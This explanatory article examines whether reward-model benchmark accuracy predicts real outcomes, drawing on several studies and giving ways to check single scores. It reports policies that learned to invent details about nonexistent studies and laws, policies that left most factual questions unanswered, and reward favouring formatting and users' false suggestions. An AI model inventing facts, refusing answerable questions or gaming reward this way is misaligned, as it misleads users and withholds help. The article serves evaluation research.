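Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that accuracy predicts results in practice. It ran 113 reward models on its benchmark, which mostly offers four answers per prompt, and also had each model choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on those tests.

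This is a strong relationship between averages, but it doesn't predict what happens on a single prompt. The highest-scoring reward model had an accuracy of 84.1% across the benchmark but only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". Even within one kind of prompt, 80% accuracy could mean that the reward model has an 80% chance of being right on every prompt, or that it is always right on four-fifths of them and always wrong on the rest. In the second case, generating more answers to a prompt it always gets wrong won't help.

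Benchmarks are also less informative about trained policies. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Very weak reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they and the policy had different starting models or training prompts. The researchers therefore recommend copying the method behind a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

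Wang and colleagues show that equal accuracy can guarantee little. Their Qwen and Llama reward models were trained on the same pool of comparisons, and both scored 79.8% on held-out pairs. The researchers tested the trained policies on ordinary factual questions and on questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
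|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model rewarded confident details, so policies trained with it almost always invented them, although the starting models already did so most of the time. Policies trained with the Llama reward model typically told users how to look up the answer. Neither reward model gave much weight to correctness. Answers that repeated a user's false suggestion got about the same reward as answers that didn't, although their true quality was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower.

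Accuracy is more informative when it is measured on the same task and the same kind of answers. In the tests by Gui and colleagues, it predicted where limiting the number of candidates would help almost as well as their own measure, which looks only at the highest scores. Accuracy scored 0.972 and their measure 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But limiting the number clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases, too few to show which predictor is better. Accuracy can also fail to reveal a problem. In one of their simulations, quality declined as the number of candidates grew, even though the scores put 83% of pairs in the right order.

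Personal preferences are harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how closely benchmark rankings of reward models matched the models' rankings in practice. Its own benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. Two earlier benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

### How to check one score

Anyone with access to the training data can check what a response's score is likely to reflect by looking up the comparisons closest to that response. If the response recommends a drug dose and judges of similar answers chose between a correct dose and a wrong one, the score may reflect that difference. If they chose only between a friendly and a curt version of the same advice, the score probably reflects tone. When there are no similar comparisons, the score is extrapolated from less similar ones.

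Comparing a response's score with that of a reference answer to the same prompt removes the arbitrary offset. If the response scores 1 point above an expert-approved reference, the reward model predicts that judges would prefer it 73% of the time. *WildReward* (2026) found that the size of such gaps was a reliable guide to whether its reward models had picked the right answer on a benchmark. The gap is a less reliable guide after best-of-n selection, which favours responses whose gaps are too large. So it also helps to have a person or another AI judge compare the two answers directly, in both orders.

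A second evaluator that was not used to choose the response can correct for selection error. In the best-of-16 example, an independent evaluator with errors of the same size would score the winner 1.25 on average, which is its true average quality. If the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score averages 1.88, well above the true quality. Evaluators with different training data and base models are therefore more useful than several versions of one reward model.

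Rewriting a response can show what its score depends on. Wang and colleagues rescored answers using eight rules that each removed one feature, such as formatting, disclaimers or a closing summary, and left the rest of the text unchanged. For the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the extra reward that was not matched by quality. With the Llama reward model, it accounted for at most 4%.

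The same test works on a single answer. If removing its headings eliminates its lead over another answer, the headings caused the lead. The opposite test is to make the answer wrong by changing a name, a number or a step in the argument. If the score barely moves, it doesn't reflect whether that part is correct.

The strongest check is to verify the response without preference scores, by running the code, redoing the calculation or reading the cited source. With enough verified answers, a developer can also set a safe limit on the number of candidates in best-of-n. Gui and colleagues used half of their checked prompts to choose that number and the other half to test the choice. In the six programming cases where high scores were misleading, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input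 nobody tried, and a correct final number doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound.
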